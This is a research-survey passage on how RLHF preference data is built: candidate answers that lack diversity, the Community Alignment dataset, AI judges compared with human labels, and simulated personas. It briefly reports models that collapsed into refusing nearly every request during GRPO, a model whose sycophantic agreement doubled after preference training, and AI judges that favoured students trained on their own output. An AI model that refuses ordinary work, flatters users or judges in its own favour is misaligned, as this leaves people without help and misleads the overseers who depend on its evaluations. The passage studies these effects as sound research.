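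Developers usually sample answers with some randomness, which they control through a setting called temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers, since answers can differ in wording but share the same outlook. For example, four GPT-4o answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!"

The coverage figures depend on the GPT-4o judge. On the hand-picked answers, it agreed with the team's labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional scale and 88–91% on the survival scale. The team chose those answers to be clearly distinct, so ordinary ones may be harder to classify. If the judge wrongly called just 4% of secular answers traditional, it would report a traditional answer in 15% of sets that had none. If it made this mistake 20% of the time, it would report coverage of at least 59%, so the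 actual error rate must be much lower than 20%. The judge could also miss traditional answers, which would make true coverage higher than reported. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than comparisons between sampling methods scored by the same judge.

### How training can remove a minority's answer

Preference training can itself make some answers rare. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that when people's preferences conflict, RLHF greatly over-represents the majority's choice, and argues that the resulting models will also struggle to produce varied answers.

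Suppose a model is equally likely to give a grieving user a spiritual or a secular answer, and 60% of raters prefer the secular one. The fitted reward gap is about 0.41, so training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the secular answer by e^(0.41/β), as in the earlier example. If the drift penalty β is 1, the model gives the secular answer 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model gives the secular answer about 98% of the time.

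If the developer then samples four new answers from this model for a second round of labels, only about 7% of sets will contain a spiritual answer, compared with 94% in the first round. Most raters in the second round could not express the preference that 40% of raters had in the first. People would still choose every label themselves, but the earlier training would largely have determined which answers they could choose from.

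Actual training involves more than two kinds of answer and rarely reaches the exact optimum. The calculation also doesn't show how much of the lean in the 21 models came from preference training, since their pretraining text could have produced some of it.

### Training on answers that hardly differ

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether standard training methods could learn a value from existing preference data. They chose PRISM because its raters and topics gave the methods a good chance of success. About 1,500 people contributed to it, including demographically balanced groups from the United States and the United Kingdom, and many of the conversations concern values. PRISM's creators drew candidate answers to a person's opening message from 21 models. They then sampled all the answers to later messages from the model the person had first preferred, which narrowed the choice further.

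The team kept PRISM's opening prompts but replaced the human labels with labels from a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition. This simulated a rater with one fairly consistent taste. The team then compared three sources of candidate answers: Llama 3.3 sampled normally, the original answers from 21 models, and Llama 3.3 instructed to write four answers that "represent diverse values".

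They used each set to adapt a small and a large Llama model with four methods: putting ten examples of chosen answers in the model's prompt, training the model to imitate such answers, direct preference optimization, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers the model gives to one prompt. The judge compared each adapted model with the original on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means no detectable shift towards the value. The table gives the results for the large model after direct preference optimization.

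| Value to learn | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

The ordinary answers gave the methods little to learn from. When four answers are equally secular, the judge has no basis for choosing the most traditional one, and the team broke such ties arbitrarily. Direct preference optimization then learns from differences unrelated to tradition, and imitation trains the model on a chosen answer that is still secular. GRPO makes an answer more likely when it scores above the model's other attempts, so it makes little progress if all the attempts are alike.

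Zhang and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that all the methods failed with ordinary answers, because the three training methods reached win rates of 60–65% for survival values with the 21 models' answers. The deliberately varied answers beat the 21 models' answers in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size, the exception being the small model with survival examples in its prompt. The GRPO comparisons are less well controlled than the others, because the team often set a stronger penalty for drift with the ordinary answers, after some models had collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to nearly everything.

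The same judge chose the labels and measured the results, so the experiment tests whether training can pass on the judge's preferences, even if the judge is wrong about what counts as traditional. A rater who cares about only one value is close to a best case for learning that value. If training on ordinary answers can barely capture this rater's preferences, it will probably do worse with people who also care about accuracy and length. For the same reason, the high win rates in the last column may overstate how well human labels on varied answers would work.

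### Why one model did better than 21

Adding models helps only if they answer differently. If each of the 21 models has about a 4% chance of giving a traditional answer, four answers from four different models still have only about a 15% chance of including one.

When one model writes four answers together, it can make each one differ from those before it. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised average coverage from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although neither was named in the instruction. The models could therefore write such answers but rarely did so by default.

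For 60% of sets to include a traditional answer, each independently drawn answer would need about a 20% chance of being traditional. Answers written together as a set can reach 60% with fewer traditional answers. If 60% of sets contained exactly one and the rest contained none, only 15% of all answers would be traditional. Independent draws at that rate would put a traditional answer in just 48% of sets.

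The instruction doesn't always work. When the team used it for the message about procrastinating, one of GPT-4o's answers suggested spending five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. But Qwen2.5's four answers all welcomed the chat, and none urged the user to start working at once. Even when the answers differ, what counts as a diverse set of values still depends on the model. A religious rater, for example, may get a spiritual answer that sounds like an outsider's idea of faith.

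The test of this remedy also covered only two scales, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge makes their positive result weaker than their negative one. Ordinary sampling's failure on two major dimensions is enough to show that it can hide common preferences, but the remedy's success on those two doesn't establish that it would uncover others.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same options, which PRISM doesn't allow because it has one person per prompt. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, more than four times as many as in PRISM.

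Llama 3.3 wrote all the candidate answers. Annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and a default one for the first message, and among four varied answers for later messages. Llama also drafted the team's 1,146 prepared English prompts, while annotators wrote other opening prompts and all the follow-up messages. So when a conversation began with a prepared prompt, the first human contribution was choosing an answer.

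The team told annotators to follow their own opinions, not an outside standard. It removed more than 350 people who failed its quality checks, some of whom had pasted explanations or appeared to have used AI to write them. All annotators needed some English, even if they worked in another language, so the data may not represent people who speak no English.

Answers that differ in values can still be alike in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared how readily the chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user in an English part of the dataset. Of 9,432 pairs, 67.8% were equally agreeable, while the chosen answer was more agreeable in 16.5% and less agreeable in 15.7%. Raters showed no clear preference for agreement when the answers differed in it, but in most pairs they had no chance to show one. To study that preference, a developer would have to deliberately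 vary the answers' agreement with the user as well as their values.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Research on open-ended requests also suggests that models' answers overlap, although how much is disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 such requests 50 times. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts score 1. Answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

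Some of the overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe an iPhone case. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page, though models from one company may share training data.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that *Artificial Hivemind* had no suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, but two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will score higher even if their ideas differ. They found that answers to the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling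 method meant to increase variety. A gap remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

The two teams' results are closer on how often models repeat one idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had supplied. If a developer drew four of the newer models' answers at random, all four would compare time to a river about 42% of the time, and raters would then have to choose mainly on wording.

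However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so now. The models may be reproducing a common human habit. Even if that explains the similarity, a rater who wants another metaphor still can't choose one that isn't offered. General similarity is also an imperfect guide to whether the options leave out some values. A river and a thief could express the same outlook on time, while two similar messages of condolence could differ on whether to mention God.

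Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request changed the answers. The most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. Since the rewording did not clearly add new ideas, a developer who uses this kind of remedy should check what the new options contain.

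### What a choice leaves unexplained

Even when the options are varied, a rater's choice doesn't show why they preferred an answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked where annotators looked while reading. In one example, a user had asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other included a strange remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon. The annotator paid particular attention to the remark and chose the second answer as more helpful. Someone who saw only the label might assume that this answer gave better cooking advice. The remark may have influenced the choice, but people also look longer at things that merely puzzle them.

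A finer scale doesn't solve this problem. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues recorded whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. In the coding tasks, a response could earn a high mark for working correctly or for having good comments, which the guidelines told annotators to check.

Some researchers try to use models to infer raters' reasons from their choices afterwards. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) had a model read choices from Arena and infer preferences such as a liking for concise answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles that could explain a set of labels and uses AI annotators to test them. But several principles can fit the same choices. If the secular answers in a dataset are also the shorter ones, a preference for brevity and a preference for secular advice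 predict the same labels. These methods also add a model's interpretation to the account of what people wanted.

Asking raters directly for their reasons gives better evidence, although people don't always know them. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. One preferred an answer for its "measured advice" and its point that children develop at their own pace. A religious rater could also write that none of the four answers mentioned faith, which they couldn't convey by choosing among them.

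Raters could express part of that complaint through absolute ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that pairwise choices tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and that absolute ratings preserve more of people's individual views. A religious rater could give all four secular answers a low score. The developer would then know that something was wrong but would need an explanation to learn what was missing.

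### Options that people write or edit

Developers can also take options from sources other than models. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses comments from Reddit and, like negatively correlated sampling, selects them for contrast. Its software favours comments that are similar to the request but unlike those already chosen, rejects pairs with a similarity of 0.8 or more, and mixes popular with unpopular comments and emotionally positive with negative ones. The options can include views that a chatbot would seldom express unprompted, but only those that Reddit's users post. Comments that differ in emotional tone may also reflect the same values.

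Experts supplied some of the options in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. The team paired answers that experts had written or approved with model answers they had rejected as inadequate under a given ethical framework. This lets an expert introduce a view that no model offered. It also risks teaching the reward model to recognise the experts' writing style instead of the framework, particularly if most of the preferred answers come from people and all the rejected ones from models. The team reduced this risk by also pairing acceptable model answers with unacceptable ones.

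Editing a model's response takes less work than writing one from scratch, but the result stays closer to what the model wrote. *HelpSteer3* (2025) had people revise model responses, then paired good revisions with bad ones to train a model that judges edits. The human editors kept most of each response's opening text. A model trained to imitate their edits often copied the original, possibly because copying matched most of what the editors had produced. Light editing of secular advice on grief will probably improve the advice but leave it secular.

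Adding human-written options also doesn't ensure that raters will choose them. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) asked 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students to compare human- and model-written items for two reading tests. The participants often preferred the model-written items, partly because the human writers had interpreted the instructions more loosely. Following a test's instructions differs from giving good advice, but the result suggests that raters could reject a human answer with an unusual view because it is less tidy. Having a model polish every option to the same standard would remove that disadvantage, but it might also change the views they express.

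A simpler addition is a box in which raters can describe the answer they wanted. Zhang and colleagues included one in their exploratory study for people who found none of the options suitable. The box helps only if people fill it in themselves, and the similar chatbot answers in the crowdworker surveys suggest that some may not. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human responses to three prompts for comparison with the models' responses. They suspected that models had written most of the submissions, and left them out of the comparison.

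## Comparisons of AI labels with human labels

A developer can avoid hidden model use by giving the rater's job to a model and recording its choices as AI labels. The remaining question is whether those choices can replace people's. Researchers have mostly tested this by counting how often a model and a person pick the same response, or by training one assistant on each kind of label and asking people which assistant they prefer.

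### How a model produces a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study first released in 2023, describes the labelling procedure. The model that does the labelling, called the judge, receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the request with two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2. The text ends with "Preferred Response=". A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the developer takes the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" has 0.30, the label is 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. The developer can fit the reward model directly to these fractions.

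Judges often favour a response because of its position, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If response B to the career prompt gets 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, its label is 0.7. They also had the judge write out its reasoning before choosing. When the judge was given basic instructions, this raised agreement with human labels by a little over one percentage point on each task.

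The 0.7 measures how strongly one model favors B under one set of instructions, not the share of people who prefer B. An AI judge could give B 0.99 on a pair that divides people evenly.

A developer can give the judge written principles instead of only asking which response is better. Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which Lambert's *Lecture 7* describes as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. People wrote a "constitution", a list of principles such as whether an answer encourages violence. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, to produce demonstrations. A model then received a prompt, some of the principles and two answers, and chose one of the answers. The Constitutional AI paper introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic still used human preferences, mixing them with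 AI preferences to train its reward model.

Two 2023 projects spread the use of AI labels. Stanford's AlpacaFarm used models to simulate raters so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt, and developers paired the highest-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one.

### What open pipelines do now

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI in enough detail to trace where the labels come from. The preference signals it lists for the chat model include no human labels. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT judge labelled 125,000 of the pairs. For another 125,000, the developers used no judge. They had a large model, Qwen3 32B, and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, answer the same prompt,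 and recorded the large model's answer as preferred. A further 10,000 pairs came from longer conversations that models had helped to write.

The pairs without a judge have the form of preference data, but their labels record only an assumption that bigger models answer better. In a test on the reasoning version of the model, training it to prefer the large model's answers to the small model's still raised its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 72.9, while training it to imitate the large model's answers lowered the score to 64.5.

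The judged pairs were harder to get right. The team first tried a newer judge and newer models to write the candidate responses, but the results were worse than with the older data. They suspect that the responses were all so good that there was too little difference between them to learn from. They then included responses from weak models in every set and used the worst response as the rejected one. They also found that the GPT judge favoured long answers and that the larger model wrote longer ones, so they kept only those chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. At the end, the team also used their own judgment, choosing the final version partly by trying out the candidate versions, which they call a "vibe test".

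*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after training on this preference data. The rate was lower when the model was trained on only the GPT-judged pairs than on only the size-based pairs. Nobody trained the same model on human labels, so the result doesn't show that human labels would have led to less sycophancy, and human raters can reward agreement too.

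Other developers, including NVIDIA, combine the two kinds of label. Liu and colleagues call their human-verified labels "gold" and their model-made ones "silver". They trained on the silver labels and used the gold ones to find where the reward model went wrong. This first stage covered about a million pairs. In the second stage, models and reward models filtered tens of millions more without human review, and the final training set had 26 million pairs. People in this project therefore never reviewed most of the training pairs, although human judgments guided the selection. Outsiders know much less about commercial laboratories, which, according to Lambert, still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

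### Which assistant do people prefer?

Lee and colleagues trained assistants on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. People then compared the resulting assistants with each other and with the starting model.

| Share of comparisons won, as judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
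|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on AI labels, against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Trained on human labels, against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Trained on AI labels, against trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

On the first two tasks, the results of training on AI labels and training on human labels did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On the third task, people rated 88% of the answers as harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either. The difference between AI and human labels was significant on this task, but evasive answers also count as harmless, and the test did not measure whether the answers were useful.

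These experiments used a large model's labels to train a much smaller model. To test whether the judge had to be larger, the team had a judge the same size as the trained model label the summaries. It agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. Yet people preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the large judge. One possible explanation is that many of the small judge's mistakes were close to random, which would have shrunk the gaps between scores without reversing them.

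The team also tried a version without a reward model, in which the judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting assistant were exactly the same model. People preferred the trained assistant to the starting one 66% of the time, so a model can improve using its own judgments. However, the model had already learned to follow instructions, and any human demonstrations in that training would have shaped its judgments.

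The study is old. An even result between two assistants also doesn't show that they are alike, because two equal groups of people with opposite tastes would produce the same 50% win rate. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that training on human labels sometimes led to invented facts and training on AI labels sometimes led to clumsier sentences, but a blind check of 70 examples showed no significant difference.

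More recent comparisons have had mixed results. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, synthetic data was competitive with human data at small budgets, but in Liu and colleagues' project, models working alone did worse than unaided people, especially on subjective pairs.

*Tulu 3* (2024) compared five AI judges from OpenAI and Meta on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses. Models trained on the different judges' labels performed similarly, though those trained on GPT-4o's labels did slightly better. The five judges may share biases, so similar results don't show that their labels are sound.

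Lambert says that later research favours sending difficult pairs to people and most of the rest to models, but that no study has established the right balance across all domains. According to a rule of thumb he repeats from early debates, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels reduces only the noise, so the low price of AI labels is less of an advantage than it seems. The rule also depends on the human labels coming from people who didn't consult a model.

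### What an agreement rate hides

Lee and colleagues set their AI judge's 78% agreement with human annotators on pairs of summaries against an earlier estimate that people agreed with one another on 73–77% of such pairs. But they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. If the estimate for people also includes closer calls, the comparison overstates how well the judge does relative to people.

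Even with a fairer sample, there would be a deeper problem, because an agreement rate averages over people. Suppose 75% of a large group of raters like detailed answers and 25% like plain ones. They judge 300 pairs of responses. Everyone makes the same choice on 100 pairs, and the two groups always make opposite choices on the other 200. Two randomly drawn raters then agree on all of the first 100 pairs and, on average, on 62.5% of the other 200, or 75% overall. The table compares a randomly drawn rater with two possible judges.

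| Who labels | Agreement with all raters | With the majority | With the minority | With the minority, on disputed pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A person drawn afresh for each pair | 75% | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| Judge that always follows the majority | 83% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Same judge, but wrong on 25 of the undisputed pairs | 75% | 92% | 25% | 0% |

The judge in the last row has exactly the human agreement rate, yet it never gives the minority's answer on a disputed pair. The judge in the middle row appears better than a person because it never gives the minority's answer either. Human labels from the same group would have recorded the minority's choice on a quarter of the disputed comparisons. A reward model fitted to these labels, with one score per response, would still rank the majority's favourites first, but the gaps between scores would be smaller. A researcher could also find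 the disagreement in the human labels, but not in those from either judge.

If developers know who the raters are, they can expose the problem by reporting agreement separately for different groups of raters. If they don't, they can collect several human labels on each pair and check whether the judge's probabilities track how those labels split. Lee and colleagues' measure doesn't allow this check because it converts each of the judge's probabilities into a single choice before counting agreements.

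### Judges and their relatives

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. It matters when the judge, or a model trained on its output, wrote some of the candidate responses. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the second case, in which one model writes the training data and the same model or a related one later acts as judge.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, starting from versions that had had only pretraining so that no other model's style was already there. Then they compared the students in pairs on two standard sets of questions, with the teachers as judges. To measure the advantage, they took the win rate that a judge gave its own student and compared it with the average that this student received from both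 judges:

leakage score = ½[(W₁₁ − M₁)/M₁ + (W₂₂ − M₂)/M₂]

W₁₁ is the first student's win rate according to its own teacher, and M₁ is the average of its win rates from the two teachers. W₂₂ and M₂ are the same quantities for the second student. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student averages 50% and the score is 20%.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
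|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other student's teacher is. Both pairs with a large score include Gemini. Gemini may account for most of the bias, or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favoured its own student over the other's. The score compares judges only with each other, so it would not detect a preference that both share.

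The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. In the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison with Mistral students, Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

| Relationship between judge and data-writing model | Leakage score |
|---|---:|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data-writing model trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
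| Older series from the same company | 2.8% |

The older judges were also weaker, so some of the drop in the last row may be due to their lower ability rather than their distance.

These figures concern demonstrations. In the test of preference labels, the students first learned from human-written text and then produced two responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better one. After direct preference optimization on these labels, the score was only 5.2%. A judge's preferences seem to transfer much less readily through its choices than through the text it writes. But the judge had little variety to choose from because both responses came from the same student, so the effect might be larger with candidates from many models. When the team mixed model-written demonstrations with human-written ones, the score rose with the model-written share, and there was no threshold below which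 the effect disappeared.

The reason a judge favours such text is only partly clear. Earlier research found that models can recognise their own writing, and suggested that this leads them to prefer it. Recognition can't explain the students' advantage, because the judges did no better than chance at identifying their own student's answers. A simple classifier sorted answers among the three students with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had evidently picked up habits of style or layout from their teachers.

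To test whether those habits matter, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers with the content unchanged. Removing features of style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. The Llama–Gemini score fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% in both cases. Familiar style appears to account for a good part of the bias. But the rewriting model added its own style to every answer, so the experiment can't precisely measure how much each feature contributes.

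Another possible explanation is that a strong model prefers its own kind of answer because that answer is better. Comparing judges with one another can't rule this out, but human labels can help. The team collected pairs that people had already judged, in which one response came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on the output of OpenAI's models. They compared two mistakes that GPT-4 could make: choosing the related model's response when people preferred the other, and the reverse. The first was more common by 17.8 percentage points. GPT-4 thus favored the related models' responses more than people did, although a general preference for some feature of those responses, such as their length, would produce the same result.

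The judge should be unrelated to the models that wrote the candidate responses, but such a judge is hard to identify because developers seldom disclose which models' output they trained on.

### Earlier scores in the judge's prompt

Human raters who see a suggestion tend to follow it, and models can do the same. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance. In one condition the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another it also saw a note that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and a "prior score" that contained no information about the text, because the researchers had drawn it at random from below 4.

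Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when shown the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while the effect on two of the Llama models was close to zero. Many texts were near the acceptance mark, so these small shifts lowered Claude's acceptance rate by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

It is doubtful that this is anchoring in the strict sense. In a closer look at a few of the models, including the note changed the scores markedly, but the exact value of the earlier score made little difference within the range tested. The judges may have been responding to being told that somebody had already rejected the text. All the earlier scores were low, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the ratings.

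Another test used real classification data with human labels. When the judge saw a wrong earlier label, it switched from the correct label to the wrong one in 10% of the cases it had judged correctly, and it failed to make 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. In the scoring test, neither asking for written reasoning nor warning the judge to ignore the note reduced the effect.

Developers who score and revise answers over several rounds could easily introduce this error, because programs often pass the whole history to the next call. The scores would then look like independent opinions even though each partly repeats the last. Developers can avoid this by leaving the earlier scores out of the history, which isn't possible with a person who remembers them.

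### When openness and written principles are enough

AI labels are cheap, and they can be checked in ways that human labels can't. The Olmo team could find that its judge favored longer responses and filter the data to counter this. Lee and colleagues could have their model judge every pair in both orders, whereas a person can't judge a pair a second time without being influenced by the first. Because the labels are disclosed, anyone who distrusts the judge can also relabel the data with another one.

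AI labeling can be repeated only while the judge model remains available. Li and colleagues had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for one of their later experiments because Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5. A developer who wants an auditable dataset should therefore store the judge's instructions and probabilities with each label, and preferably use a model whose weights are public.

Written principles answer the objection best when a developer has the right to set the standard and can state it clearly. If a company decides that its assistant must not help with burglary, it doesn't need to survey raters' preferences. People make the judgment when they write the rule, and the model only applies the rule. People can then compare a sample of the model's decisions with the text of the rule and clearly identify mistakes.

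The defence is weaker when the principle leaves the real decision to the model. "Choose the more helpful answer" doesn't specify whether five plain lines of career advice are better than a page with headings, so the judge relies on its own taste. More detailed criteria may not help if a model writes them. Lambert describes a common method in which a person writes a general template, a model turns it into 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each prompt, and a model scores the answers. The template still reflects the person's intention, but a model decides what counts as essential in each case.

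A set of principles cannot supply information that its writers lack. If a dataset is meant to show what users want, an AI judge can at best reproduce what developers already believe about users and what models have already learned about them. Developers can use a sample of human labels to estimate and correct the judge's errors, or instruct the judge to answer as particular kinds of people would. For the minority in the table above, either method would first require labels from members of that minority to show what the judge was getting wrong.

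## Tests of simulated personas against real people

If simulated personas judged like the people they describe, a developer could learn what a retired farmer thinks of the two career answers without having to recruit one. Researchers have tested this by asking personas and people the same questions, and the results depend heavily on how they define a match.

### How a persona becomes a rater

The simplest persona is a list of demographic traits in the model's prompt, such as age, region, education and politics. Developers can add a biography, written by the person being simulated or invented by a model. They can also add the transcript of an interview with a real person, that person's answers to hundreds of survey questions, or pairs of responses the person has already compared. Researchers often call a persona built from one real person's data a digital twin.

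To get a preference label, the developer adds this description to an AI judge's usual prompt and asks which response the person would prefer.

For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) drew profiles from individual records in a US Census Bureau survey and added personality traits and values. GPT-4 rejected contradictory profiles and wrote further details, which left 1,586 personas. GPT-4 then answered questions from PRISM without seeing a profile, and rewrote each answer to suit one persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer and labeled the pairs accordingly. When GPT-4 played the personas and judged the pairs, it agreed with these labels 96% of the time. The dataset has 200 pairs per persona, or 317,200 in total.

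Preference data from simulated personas is mainly for researchers who design methods to serve people with conflicting tastes. They can't easily go back to PRISM's raters for each new model, but they can have the same personas judge it. They also know which persona gave each label, so they can check whether a method recovers the differences between personas. *PAL* (2024), for example, used a dataset with a chosen number of personas to test a method for learning several kinds of taste at once. Personas used this way must disagree consistently, but they needn't match real people. A match is necessary if a developer trains an assistant on the personas' labels and claims that it reflects what nurses or farmers want.

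The evidence that PERSONA's personas match real people is thin. Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people, assigned four to each of 20 personas, and asked them to answer ten questions as that persona would. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because these participants were also imitating the personas, the test shows only that GPT-4 and people interpret a description similarly. Both could be wrong about the people it describes.

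### Three standards of success

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model's answers match the attitudes of a real group when its prompt describes members of that group. They state that this fidelity does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

A set of personas can match a population's average answer, the spread of its answers, or each person's answer. Suppose ten people rate response B, the career answer with headings, from 1 to 7. Five dislike it and give it 2, and the other five like it and give it 6. The table compares three sets of ten personas with these people. Accuracy is 1 − d/6, where d is the average distance between a persona's rating and the rating of the person it simulates, and 6 is the scale's range.

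| Personas' ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All give 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Five give 2 and five give 6, matched to people at random | 4 | 2 | 0.67 (expected) |
| Five give 2 and five give 6, each matching its person | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |

The people's average is 4 and their standard deviation is 2. In the first row the average is right but the spread has collapsed, so a developer would conclude that everyone finds B passable. In the second row the spread is right too, but the personas contain no information about who likes headings. Both rows have an accuracy of 0.67, so a score can look respectable even when the simulation captures nothing about individuals.

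When raters only choose between A and B, a set of personas that matches people's average choice on one pair also matches how they split. Across many pairs, though, the personas can still differ from one another less than people do. People who like headings will choose them repeatedly, while personas that each choose at random could split evenly on every pair without any of them having a consistent taste.

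A developer who wants a single reward model for everyone mainly needs the averages. Even here, the gain from simulating groups can be small. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how groups answer surveys without using any individual's records. It got the direction of group differences right in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions from survey series it had seen, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones. That figure is 5.6% if the national result is used as the prediction for every group, so simulating the groups separately improved the prediction by about one percentage point.

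### Simulating 32 annotators

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can reproduce the preference labels of particular people. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset and chose A, B or "neutral". Twenty-one judged which response was more helpful and 21 judged which was more harmless, with ten people doing both. Each made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200.

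The team recorded each annotator's judgments and logged what the annotator opened on the page, in what order and for how long. Annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained their choices aloud.

For each annotator, the team kept 60 judgments for testing and drew between one and eight examples from the other 40. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which response they would choose. The table gives the share of labels predicted correctly, averaged over four models and, where the prompt included examples, over four example counts. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

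| Personal data in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and page log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

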